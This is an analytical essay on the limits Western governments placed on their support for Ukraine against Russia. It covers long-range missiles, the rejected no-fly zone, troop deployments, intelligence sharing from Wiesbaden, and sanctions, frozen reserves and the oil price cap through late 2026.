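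The next known supply was to come from Turkey. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was ready to let Turkey transfer 70 ATACMS and 12 M270 launchers, which fire the same ammunition as HIMARS, according to РБК-Україна's *ATACMS для України* (2026). The Bulgarian site Crimes.bg says the missiles are M39s, the 165-kilometre version from 2023, and that Turkey wanted to clear out old stock. Congress had 15 days to object, while most of its members were on holiday. No public report confirms that the missiles have arrived.

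A missile of that range suits what the administration now says it wants. At a meeting of Ukraine's supporters on 17 November 2026, Colby backed "midrange strikes" on the supply lines behind the front. He criticised deep strikes, which he said "have not been effective in driving an end to the war". He said attacks on the warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, had "probably hardened the Russian public's resolve" and the Kremlin's willingness to escalate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (2026). Ukraine claims that the company sells equipment the Russian army uses, which the company denies. Trump wants Ukraine to stop hitting refineries and diesel plants because he blames the strikes for a global shortage.

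Britain and Germany both once followed Washington's limits, though in Biden's last year Britain wanted more permission and Germany resisted. By late 2026 both were defending strikes that the United States wanted to discourage. Germany has dropped its range limits on the weapons it does supply. Cyprus Mail's *German minister rejects US criticism of Kyiv’s deep strikes as ‘stupid’* (2026) reported that Pistorius called Colby's criticism "quite a stupid thing". Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said that the strikes had bought time and saved lives. The dispute had moved from whether Ukraine could use Western missiles to whether it should make such attacks at all.

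Ukraine escaped most of the Western limits by building its own long-range drones and missiles. In spring 2024, its drones were hitting targets more than 1,000 kilometres inside Russia, while the United States still did not allow Ukraine to fire American rockets across the border. Suppliers could object to the drone strikes but could not forbid them. Most of these drones carry far less explosive than a Storm Shadow, whose warhead weighs about 450 kilograms, so they are better against refineries and fuel tanks than against bunkers or bridges. Newer Ukrainian missiles such as the FP-7 should narrow that gap. At the November meeting, the Ukrainian defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said Ukraine planned to more than triple its deep-strike capability within a year, according to Fakti.bg.

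But home-made weapons do not make Ukraine wholly independent. Zelensky has complained that American limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite network, are causing deaths. Asked about the limits, Colby declined to comment, then said that Washington was taking steps consistent with its support for defence and midrange strikes. Ukraine resumed its attacks on refineries on 15 October, after Russia ignored an "energy ceasefire" that Trump had announced. Britain is developing cheap long-range weapons for Ukraine that need no American parts or data.

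## Troops, air cover and intelligence

Western governments eventually sent most of the weapons they had refused, but they have barely loosened the limits on using their own forces. Biden ruled out American troops before the invasion began, and no NATO country has since sent combat units to Ukraine or fighter jets to protect its skies. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) identifies three limits that held until January 2025, when the study ends. NATO soldiers did not fight openly in Ukraine, NATO did not impose a no-fly zone, and nobody used airfields in NATO countries to strike the Russian army. During that period, American officers in Germany sent Ukraine the coordinates of Russian units.

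### The no-fly zone

In the first days of the invasion, Zelensky called Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, from a bunker. The Public's *Stoltenberg explained why NATO did not close the sky over Ukraine* describes the call, drawing on Stoltenberg's memoirs. Zelensky said he accepted NATO's decision not to send ground troops, though he disagreed with it, and asked NATO to stop Russian planes, drones and helicopters from attacking.

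A no-fly zone is an area where a military power threatens to shoot down any aircraft that enters without permission. NATO's foreign ministers discussed and rejected the idea on 4 March 2022. According to NATO's transcript, Stoltenberg told reporters that the alliance would have to send fighters into Ukrainian airspace and shoot down Russian planes, which could end in "a full-fledged war in Europe". Arab News' *Stoltenberg* reports that he warned a week later that NATO would also have to destroy Russian air defences in Ukraine and around Belarus and Russia. Russia's long-range missiles can reach far into Ukraine from across the border, so NATO pilots could not have patrolled safely while those launchers were working, and the operation might have begun with NATO bombing Russia.

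Local 10 (2022), an American broadcaster, said that Russia could trigger Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, by shooting down a NATO warplane. That is legally doubtful if the plane was over Ukraine, because the treaty covers only attacks in certain areas. But a government that had just lost a pilot would have been unlikely to base its response on the treaty's wording alone.

On 4 March 2022 Stoltenberg refused a no-fly zone, warning of a war that would draw in more countries and kill more people. He did not give nuclear weapons as the reason. Biden was blunter, telling Democratic members of Congress on 11 March that sending in planes and tanks with American crews was "called World War III". NATO had enforced no-fly zones over Bosnia in the 1990s and Libya in 2011, against governments without nuclear weapons. Those governments also had much weaker air defences than Russia, so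 NATO could have expected heavy losses over Ukraine even if nobody had feared a nuclear war.

A no-fly zone would also have helped Ukraine less than Zelensky hoped, because Russia was doing much of the damage with artillery and missiles, which patrolling fighter jets could not stop. Philip Breedlove, a retired American general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, favoured a partial zone for humanitarian purposes. A Ukrainian reporter raised this with Stoltenberg, who gave the same answer as before. NATO would have had to enforce even a small zone, and Russia could have tested it with a single aircraft.

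NATO has since fired at Russian aircraft, but only at drones and only over its own territory. In September 2025 about 20 drones entered Poland, and allied fighters shot down several. Russia did not retaliate. The drones had no crews, and neither side could claim that NATO had entered the war in Ukraine.

### Combat troops

The political scientist Alexander George found that the United States and the Soviet Union followed a "basic rule of prudence" in the Cold War, under which neither attacked the other's forces. Allison argues that both sides have taken it seriously in this war. In May 2022 Biden publicly stated the American version, promising not to send troops to fight in Ukraine or attack Russian forces as long as Russia did not attack the United States or its allies. The two militaries also set up a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes.

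Putin benefited from knowing in advance that American forces would not fight in Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College Press study, argues that Washington's warnings before the invasion had little power partly because Biden had already ruled this out. It's hard to say whether silence would have worked better. Putin might not have believed that the United States would fight Russia over a country it had no treaty to defend, and ambiguity could have encouraged Ukraine to expect help that never came.

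In March 2022, Poland's deputy prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, visited Kyiv and proposed an armed peace mission. Stoltenberg replied that NATO had no plans to put troops on the ground. Some NATO countries sent small numbers anyway. Pentagon documents that leaked in 2023 listed 97 special forces soldiers from NATO countries in Ukraine, 50 of them British. The Spectator Australia's *America’s involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed* (2025) also mentions special forces out of uniform. American military advisers went to Kyiv, and Washington later let them travel closer to the fighting. The governments involved said little about what their personnel were doing, and none admitted to a combat role.

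In February 2024 Macron publicly tried to change the policy, saying that Western governments should not rule out sending troops. French officials said they had in mind jobs such as clearing mines, cyber operations and weapons production, and that uncertainty would help deter Russia. Peskov replied that sending troops would make war with NATO inevitable, and Putin spoke of a nuclear conflict that could destroy civilisation. Germany, Britain, Poland and NATO rejected the idea within weeks. Putin then softened his tone, saying that Western troops would not change the situation on the battlefield.

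The United States opposed even a mission to train Ukrainians inside Ukraine. Victoria Nuland, a former senior State Department official, explained that Russia might attack the training bases and then see NATO territory as a legitimate target. Gitanas Nausėda, the Lithuanian president, agreed with Macron that Western governments were helping Putin by announcing what they would not do. But almost no other Western leaders wanted to show resolve by deploying troops, which suggests that they feared being drawn into the fighting more than looking predictable.

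### A European force after a ceasefire

From early 2025, European governments discussed sending troops once the fighting had stopped. Britain and France led a group called the Coalition of the Willing, partly because Trump refused to send American ground troops. In September 2025 Macron announced that 26 countries had agreed to contribute to a post-war force. Putin replied the next day that any foreign troops who arrived during the war would be legitimate targets, and that he saw no point in their presence after a lasting peace. In January 2026 Britain, France and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent to deploy the force after a peace agreement. The Russian foreign ministry again called such troops legitimate targets.

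The coalition's leaders repeated their commitment in Berlin on 19 November 2026. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) summarises their statement. They want a European-led force with American support, an American-led mission to monitor the ceasefire, continued aid to Ukraine's army, and binding commitments to respond if Russia attacks again. Each country would decide its response through its own procedures. The participants, rather than NATO, would organise the force, and they have not yet settled who would join it or what it could do. Ten days later Peskov accused the Europeans of obstructing peace with these plans.

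Waiting for a ceasefire lets the Europeans avoid sending troops into a war with Russia, but it also lets Moscow keep the troops out by continuing to fight. The plan postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to fight a nuclear power or withdraw if Russia attacks again with European soldiers in its path. The risk of such a fight might deter Russia, but it also gives European governments a reason to keep the force small and far from the front.

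In January 2025 Zelensky said that Ukraine would need at least 200,000 European soldiers, while early British and French discussions were about a force of 30,000 or fewer. European armies would struggle to supply and rotate a much larger force even if Russia had no nuclear weapons.

### What satellites, intercepts and software supplied

Western intelligence was useful before the war as well. By October 2021, according to Jones, American agencies had penetrated Russia's top political and military leadership and had learned enough to convince Biden that an invasion was likely. Biden made some of the intelligence public, which helped unite NATO but did not stop Putin. On 22 February 2022 the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was in the State Department building when senior officials learned that the attack was about to begin. Within 15 minutes they cleared a version of the warning to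 share with him.

Once the war started, American and allied aircraft over Poland, Romania and the Black Sea collected signals, and satellites photographed Russian positions. American and Baltic agencies intercepted Russian communications. Early warning helped Ukraine repel the Russian landing at Hostomel airport near Kyiv and move its air defences before Russia could destroy them. By March 2022, much of this intelligence reached Ukraine between 30 minutes and an hour after American agencies received it.

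Intelligence flights risked the kind of accident Schelling had in mind. In late September 2022, as fears of nuclear use were rising, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. The plane could carry up to 30 people. Britain accepted Moscow's explanation of a technical malfunction, but the BBC later reported that the pilot had misunderstood an instruction and believed he had permission to fire.

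Artificial intelligence helped analysts handle the volume of material. Software from the Pentagon's Project Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and marks possible vehicles or launchers for an analyst to check. One of its main users was the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose staff ran the first American headquarters for the war in Ukraine, based in Germany. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that in exercises, about 20 people in the corps could handle targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Maven's advantage was speed, not accuracy. Bloomberg reported in the same year that it identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the corps's soldiers, and did much worse in snow.

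### Wiesbaden

Most of what the public knows about the targeting work comes from *The Partnership*, Adam Entous's March 2025 investigation in *The New York Times*. Jones relies on it heavily, so his account does not independently confirm it. Entous's sources were largely officials who took part and had reason to present their work as important, but they also described disputes and mistakes.

In February 2022 Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue took more than 300 soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden, the headquarters of the US Army in Europe. Ukrainian generals visited the following month, and the Americans and their allies then set up a centre that combined reports from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other services. From May 2022 the centre, known as Task Force Dragon, sent Ukraine the coordinates of Russian positions over a secure link, with a priority level for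 each. It did not explain how it had found them, so that a leak would not expose its sources. Officers in Wiesbaden also reviewed Ukraine's target lists for HIMARS and advised on where to place the launchers and when to fire.

Until the summer of 2022, Ukraine kept its detailed plans from Washington, fearing that they would reveal weaknesses and discourage further aid. It shared more when it needed help with the Kharkiv offensive, and the Americans responded with detailed information about Russian vulnerabilities. That offensive was the partnership's greatest success. The 2023 offensive had the same kind of support and failed, so good information alone was not enough to get Ukrainian brigades through minefields.

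The officers in Wiesbaden avoided the word "target" so that officials could deny having passed targets to Ukraine. They called Russian positions on the ground "points of interest" and aircraft or missiles "tracks of interest". The distinction had some legal value. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war whom Jones cites, concluded that the United States did not become a party to the war by telling Ukraine about Russia's plans and the position of its forces. Lawyers disagreed more about information that Ukraine could use immediately to attack, and several thought that a state would become a party by taking part in decisions about what to hit. Reviewing lists of targets and recommending when to fire comes close to that.

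The table shows how the permissions grew, following Jones's account.

| Date | New permission | Limit that remained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Faster sharing of Russian troop locations and intercepted plans | No targeting data for retaking Crimea or the occupied Donbas |
| April 2022 | Targeting data on Russian forces in Crimea and the Donbas | No help with attacks on Russian territory, and no locations of the most senior Russian leaders |
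| October 2022 | Locations of warships beyond Crimea's territorial waters, and CIA help with drone attacks on the port of Sevastopol | Still no help with attacks on Russian territory |
| 2024 | American and British control over nearly every step of missile strikes on Crimea, and CIA help with some strikes inside Russia | CIA help inside Russia needed an exception, called a "variance" |

Washington could not fully control what Ukraine did with the information. In April 2022, during a routine call with their Ukrainian counterparts, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine sank it soon afterwards without telling the Americans first. American officials were angry and alarmed, but they went on sharing the positions of Russian ships. The ban on locating senior leaders also had a gap. The United States reportedly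 gave Ukraine the locations of mobile headquarters, and Ukraine killed Russian generals in some of them.

The CIA's part in the attack on Toropets shows how far the rules had loosened. In September 2024 American intelligence identified an ammunition depot there, about 470 kilometres north of the Ukrainian border. CIA officers described its weak points and the air defences on the way, calculated how many drones Ukraine would need and plotted their routes. Ukraine launched the drones and destroyed much of the depot. Biden was still refusing to let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles deep into Russia. Russian commanders would have seen little practical difference between an American missile and a Ukrainian drone on an American route, but Washington treated the drone attack as much safer.

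### The pause of March 2025

On 5 March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, two days after it had suspended arms deliveries. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that Trump had doubts about Zelensky's commitment to peace talks. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the cut-off to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. The stated purpose of the pause was to make Ukraine negotiate, though Trump had also argued from the risk of a wider war, accusing Zelensky of "gambling with World War III" when they quarrelled in the White House on 28 February. Washington resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russia had not changed its position or its nuclear posture in the meantime.

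Officials gave conflicting accounts of how much intelligence sharing had stopped. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to images it supplied through an American government programme. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence. In Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops were already in trouble, Russian forces advanced quickly during the pause and retook the town of Sudzha within days of its end. *Time* quoted a Ukrainian officer who blamed the pause for hundreds of Ukrainian deaths. But Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, so Ukraine might have lost the town anyway. The pause lasted six days, which is too short to measure its effect on the rest of the front.

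After cutting Ukraine off, the Trump administration resumed sharing intelligence and in one respect went further than before. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that American intelligence had for months been helping Ukraine to strike Russian energy sites, including refineries, and to plan the routes and timing of its drones. Trump has since asked Ukraine to stop attacking refineries. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Washington had threatened another cut-off to make Kyiv accept a draft peace plan. These changes followed Trump's view of the negotiations much more closely than they followed Russian threats.

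Europe has tried to become less dependent on the United States. In January 2026 Macron claimed that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Nobody has published figures to confirm this, and France has an interest in making the claim, but the pause in US intelligence sharing gave Ukraine good reason to look for other suppliers.

### Why intelligence went further than troops

Washington could officially deny what it was doing in Wiesbaden, but Moscow knew about it. Putin complained in May 2024 that Western specialists were choosing targets for long-range strikes with the help of Western satellites. But he could ignore help that Washington did not admit, while an American brigade would have been much harder to ignore. Early in the Cold War, Soviet pilots also fought American ones in Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist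 Austin Carson argues that such secrecy helps rivals limit a war, because publicity would pressure their leaders to respond.

The same logic may explain why the United States was willing to act directly against Russia in cyberspace. General Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, confirmed in 2022 that it had carried out offensive operations in support of Ukraine. He gave no details, but within days Russia's foreign ministry accused Washington of lowering the threshold for using information technology in combat and warned that Western cyberattacks risked a "direct military clash", as Reuters reported on 9 June 2022.

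Intelligence sharing could also grow in small steps. Officers could add one more area or one more type of target and watch how Russia reacted. Even a small combat unit, by contrast, would have broken the rule against direct fighting as soon as it came under fire. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* warns that leaders who have taken many small steps without harm may expect the next one to be safe, though they do not know where the threshold is. Jones similarly thinks that Washington accepted more risk each time it moved its own limits. Neither can show how much the risk rose.

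The targeting help was also hard to count. According to BGNES's *The New York Times*, the Pentagon published a list of the $66.5 billion in weapons it had supplied, down to three Patriot batteries. It published no such list of coordinates. Russia could declare a particular missile a red line, but it could not easily tell whether the Americans had sent 50 locations that week or 500.

Western governments were more willing to share intelligence than to send troops, partly for reasons unrelated to Russia's nuclear weapons. Sharing a satellite image does not use it up, and officers working in Germany are unlikely to be killed, so voters had less reason to object. Governments might have preferred this kind of help against a non-nuclear invader too. These advantages don't explain the ban on helping Ukraine hit targets in Russia, though, because coordinates near Belgorod were no harder to send than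 coordinates near Donetsk.

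## Sanctions and frozen money

Western governments kept their own forces out of the war and relied heavily on economic pressure. In late February 2022 Biden told an interviewer that he could either start a third world war by fighting Russia or punish it for the invasion. Fear of a wider war was therefore one reason for choosing sanctions. Putin cited sanctions when he ordered his nuclear forces onto alert on 27 February, but the next day the United States and the EU still went ahead with a ban on dealings with Russia's central bank. The sanctions had large gaps from the start, and governments have since softened several of the measures.

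### The frozen reserves

A central bank holds foreign money so that it can support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. Russia had about $630 billion in early 2022, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of it to stop the Kremlin from using it to soften the effects of other sanctions. The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar to more than 120 within two weeks. Russia's central bank doubled its interest rate to 20 percent, restricted transfers abroad and made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for roubles. By May the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. High energy prices helped a great deal. Russia's current account surplus, roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, reached about $230 billion in 2022, or about three quarters of the frozen amount.

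Russia still owns the frozen money but cannot move it. About €210 billion is in the EU, nearly all of it at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. As Russia's bonds matured, the cash built up there and earned interest. Euroclear has paid €8 billion of this income to the EU for Ukraine since July 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026).

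Until December 2025, all 27 EU governments had to renew the freeze on Russian assets every six months, which let Hungary demand concessions each time. The EU then used emergency powers to make the freeze indefinite without Hungary's consent. It also planned to lend Ukraine up to €165 billion from the frozen cash, according to Modern Ghana's *EU Moves to Indefinitely Freeze Russian Assets, Clearing Path for Ukraine Loan* (2025). Ukraine would have repaid the loan only after Russia paid war damages. EU leaders failed to agree on the plan at their December summit and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

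Belgium led the opposition because it feared that it would have to pay if a court later ruled for Russia. The other governments offered guarantees, but not enough to satisfy it. Euroclear still objects. One of its managing directors told the European Parliament in November 2026 that using the assets could scare investors and make it more expensive for Europe to attract capital (Kyiv Independent, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, 2026). The European Central Bank worries that other countries might keep fewer reserves in euros if European governments spend a depositor's money. That fear may be exaggerated, because the euro's share of world reserves has stayed at about a fifth since the 2022 freeze showed that euro reserves were not safe for a country in Russia's position. But spending the money would be a bigger step than freezing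 it, so the euro's steady share is only partly reassuring.

Russia also made threats. Medvedev wrote in December 2025 that Moscow might treat a loan backed by its assets as grounds for war. Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, said Moscow had warned that "Belgium and I personally will feel the consequences for eternity". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU's €90bn loan to Ukraine*, which quotes him, lists fear of Russian retaliation among the reasons the asset-backed plan failed. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and the retaliation that Belgium and Euroclear have described in detail is legal and financial.

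Some of that retaliation has happened. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion. Russian courts have no power in the EU, but the bank could try to seize Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). On 18 November the European Commission proposed another loan to Ukraine of up to €45 billion and reserved the right to recover it from the Russian assets. Moscow promised "painful tit-for-tat measures".

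### Banks and microchips

SWIFT is a messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. A bank without it can still move money, but more slowly and with fewer partners. In March 2022 the EU cut off seven Russian banks, and in June it added three more, including Sberbank, the largest. It left Gazprombank connected because European companies needed a way to pay for Russian gas. Russian banks turned to a domestic messaging system and to payments in Chinese yuan. In December 2023 Biden threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks delayed or refused many Russian payments in the following months, which made trade with China harder, so the threat probably disrupted Russian payments more than the SWIFT ban did.

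Third countries also weakened the export controls on chips. On the day of the invasion the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. More than 30 countries adopted similar rules. They wanted to keep chips from Russia's arms factories, but Russian missiles and drones mostly use ordinary chips that also go into cars and household appliances. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates could buy these legally and sell them on to Russia. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons had fallen by only about 10 percent from their pre-sanctions level.

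The controls did make those goods more expensive. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices Russia paid for controlled goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices other buyers paid for similar goods rose by 9 percent. If both estimates are roughly right, Russia still got most of the parts but paid nearly twice as much for them. It could afford to, since chips are a small part of the cost of a missile.

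### The oil price cap

Oil and gas taxes supplied about 40 percent of Russia's federal budget before the war, which made energy the most promising target for sanctions but also the riskiest for the West's own economies. In December 2022, ten months after the invasion, the EU stopped buying most Russian oil that came by sea. The EU, Australia and the G7 group of rich democracies also set a price cap of $60 a barrel for Russian crude sold to other countries.

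The cap applies to Western companies, because Western governments have no authority over an Indian refinery. A Greek shipowner or a London insurer may handle Russian oil only if the buyer pays no more than the cap. The rule also covers financing, brokerage and technical help, as Bluewin's *EU Sticks to Russia Price Cap Despite High Oil Prices* explains. Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers, which gave the G7 a lot of power over the trade. Washington chose a cap over a complete ban on these services because a ban might have taken millions of barrels off the market and raised prices everywhere. Poland wanted a cap of about $30 a barrel, but the other governments thought that would discourage Russia from exporting.

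Putin banned sales to buyers who observed the cap. Russia and its traders also bought hundreds of old tankers and insured them outside the West. This "shadow fleet" can carry oil at any price, but it is expensive to run, and buyers expect a discount.

The price cap's effect on revenue depends on how much oil is still shipped using Western services. Suppose a barrel would sell for $100 without sanctions, and using the shadow fleet costs the seller $12 a barrel in extra freight, insurance and discounts. Suppose a quarter of the oil uses Western services and sells at the EU's present cap of $44.10. The $12 and the quarter are invented.

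| How the oil is sold | Revenue per barrel | Loss per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Western services, cap at $44.10 | $44.10 | $55.90 |
| Shadow fleet | $88.00 | $12.00 |
| A quarter on Western services, the rest on the shadow fleet | $77.03 | $22.97 |
| The same mix, with the cap at $65 | $82.25 | $17.75 |

No exporter would accept the capped price of $44.10 a barrel if it could get $88, so oil stays on Western ships only when there are too few shadow tankers or when traders lie about the price. If the shadow fleet carried everything, the average loss would fall to $12 a barrel. Exporters have no incentive to evade the cap when oil is cheap. At a market price of $45, the cap would cost them 90 cents a barrel, far less than the shadow fleet would. The cap therefore pushes Russian oil off Western ships when prices are high, which is when the cap could hurt Russia most.

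Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, found a similar split in Russian customs records. Oil from Baltic and Black Sea ports, which used to go to Europe, sold at large discounts in early 2023. Oil from Russia's Pacific ports sold well above $60 a barrel, even though Western companies helped ship some of it.

In 2025 the EU decided to adjust its price cap on Russian crude every six months to keep it 15 percent below the average price. The formula lowered the cap to $47.60 a barrel and then to $44.10, while the United States stayed at $60. When the Iran war drove oil prices up in 2026, the formula would have raised the cap to at least $65, according to Business Standard's *European Union mulls temporary freeze on Russian crude oil price cap*. The EU suspended the adjustment for a year so that Russia would not profit from the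 increase. To get Greece's agreement, it let Greek ships keep carrying liquefied gas from the Russian Arctic, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reports. Greece wanted to protect its shipping companies, and nobody suggested that nuclear risk was a factor.

### Rosneft, Lukoil and the concessions of 2026

On 22 October 2025 Trump put sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which together exported about 3.1 million barrels a day. The sanctions froze their American assets and barred American companies from dealing with them. They also put foreign buyers and banks at risk of sanctions, which the price cap does not do. Trump said his talks with Putin never led anywhere and that he hoped the sanctions would be short-lived, according to Diena.lt's *ES ir Trumpas įvedė naujas sankcijas Rusijai*.

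Within a week Putin announced tests of the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Desyatnikov treats the tests as a response to Trump's new toughness. He adds that Putin sent his economic envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, to Washington to explain the missile, and that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called Dmitriev "a Russian propagandist". The link between the sanctions and the tests is uncertain, because a missile test takes months to prepare. Putin may have wanted to frighten Trump into lifting the sanctions, but Trump did not withdraw them.

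The sanctions probably widened the discount on Russian oil, but cheaper oil and a stronger rouble explain much more of the fall in Russia's oil income in 2025. Between January and November Russia collected 22 percent less in oil and gas taxes than a year earlier, and the new sanctions covered only the last few weeks of that period. The United States then began to make exceptions to the sanctions.

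| Date | Concession | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lukoil petrol stations outside Russia may keep trading, later extended to April 2027 | To avoid punishing their customers and suppliers |
| March 2026 | Traders may sell Russian oil already at sea, renewed twice | To ease the oil shortage during the Iran war |
| 9 October 2026 | Anyone may trade in Russian diesel until 7 April 2027 | To bring down fuel prices |
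| 16 October 2026 | Trump waives nearly all of a new sanctions law | To keep Russia at the negotiating table |

Trump waived the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which he had signed in September. It would have put tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas. Two of them, China and India, had objected (Geo News, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, 2026). Analysts also thought the law could raise oil prices just before the congressional elections. Trump wrote that he waived it to avoid pushing Russia away from the talks (Outlook India, *‘Zelenskyy Doesn’t Care’*, 2026). The White House had published no detailed justification, and the waiver has no end date (Raufoglu, *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*, 2026).

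The diesel licence followed a phone call in which Putin promised more than 300,000 tonnes at once and millions more later. American diesel then cost $6.31 a gallon, up from $3.65 a year earlier. Russia had little to spare, because Ukrainian strikes on its refineries had forced it to ban diesel exports in July. At first it allowed only 500,000 tonnes of exports when it lifted the ban, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia partially lifts ban on diesel exports after Trump-Putin deal* (2026). American officials warned ports and banks that a 2022 law still banned Russian energy imports, and two tankers bound for the United States turned away, as Veiga reports in *US-led consortium agrees to acquire assets from Russian oil company Lukoil*.

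These were the main concessions Washington had announced before the Abu Dhabi talks of 10–11 November, and it was considering more. *The Washington Post* reported, according to The New Voice of Ukraine, that American officials were ready to lift sanctions as part of a settlement, even if Russia kept the land it had taken. The Kremlin said the two governments were discussing an end to sanctions on Russia's state investment fund.

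Moscow gave little in return. UNN's *Putin agreed only to talks* (2026) relays an Axios report that Putin had agreed only to resume talks. In late November, after the Abu Dhabi talks, the *Financial Times* reported that Russian negotiators had shown little interest in business deals and wanted territory. An American official disputed this, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump's 'Art of the Deal' Strategy Backfires* (2026).

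Trump made the concessions for reasons of price and diplomacy, and press accounts of them do not mention nuclear risk. He has often said that he wants to end the war before it becomes a world war. That fear may have influenced his diplomacy in general, but it can hardly explain why he exempted diesel a month before an election.

### Growth, prices and the budget

The figures below come from Russia's statistics office, finance ministry and central bank. The statistics office has revised its growth figures for the earlier years several times.

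| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −1.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% | about 1% | 0.5–1% (forecast) |
| Inflation over the year | 11.9% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 7.1–7.6% (forecast) |
| Central bank rate at year end | 7.5% | 16% | 21% | 16% | 14% (forecast) |
| Oil and gas revenue, trillion roubles | 11.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 7.2 (January to November) |
| Budget deficit, share of GDP | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% (forecast) |

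In spring 2022 many economists expected Russia's economy to shrink by about a tenth that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent, then grew quickly as the government spent heavily on weapons and soldiers. Arms factories and the army competed with other employers for workers, which pushed up wages and prices. The central bank raised interest rates to 21 percent to slow inflation. The boom was over by 2025. The 2026 forecasts for growth, inflation and interest rates come from the central bank's October meeting, as Kommersant reported.

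Rachel Lyngaas, the US Treasury's chief sanctions economist, estimated in *Sanctions and Russia's War* (2023) that Russia's economy was more than 5 percent smaller than pre-war forecasts had predicted. Russia has since revised its growth figures upwards. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund had expected growth of 2.8 percent that year and 2.1 percent the next, or about 5 percent in total. Growth in the table comes to about 2.6 percent over the same two years, so the gap at the end of 2023 was closer to 2 percent. If the IMF forecast is extended at a little under 2 percent a year, the gap roughly closed in 2024 and has opened again since.

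This method cannot isolate the effect of sanctions. The war took hundreds of thousands of workers out of the economy, while high energy prices and military orders raised output. GDP rises when a factory builds a tank and does not fall when the tank is destroyed, so Russian households may have lost more than the gap suggests. Still, sanctions were not about to stop an economy that grew by more than 4 percent two years in a row.

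Russia's oil and gas revenue for January to September 2026 was 17 percent lower than a year earlier, even though the Iran war had raised oil prices. Urals, Russia's main export crude, sold for about $45 a barrel at the Baltic port of Primorsk before the war began on 28 February, and for $113.89 on 8 April. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) relays Reuters' explanation that Ukrainian attacks had cut production and exports, and that a stronger rouble meant the budget received fewer roubles for each dollar of oil. Russia produced 8.7 million barrels a day in August, down from 9.2 million in January.

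The finance ministry also blamed the subsidies it pays oil companies to keep fuel cheap at home when export prices are high. According to the Russian news agency APN, these came to 1.2 trillion roubles in eight months, about as much as the fall in revenue. The comparison makes the ministry's argument look stronger than it is, because Russia also paid such subsidies in 2025 and only the increase can explain a fall.

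Income recovered in the autumn. In November Russia collected 769 billion roubles, 45 percent more than a year earlier, because that month's tax was based on October's average Urals price of $101.50. Kommersant calculates that this reduced the shortfall for January to November to 10 percent. By November the price used for tax had dropped to $70.82, which will lower December's receipts. The war in the Gulf gave Russia a few months of high income, but the deficit still grew. In the first ten months of 2026 the government spent 5.23 trillion roubles more than it collected.

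### Why sanctions did not decide the war

Western governments were slow to target Russia's energy income because they needed the energy themselves. Russia collected more from oil and gas in 2022 than in any other year of the war, partly because the fear of losing Russian supplies had raised prices. That income helped it survive the months when the financial sanctions were most disruptive. A full embargo in March 2022 would have hurt Russia much more, but it would also have raised fuel prices and might have caused a deep recession in Germany.

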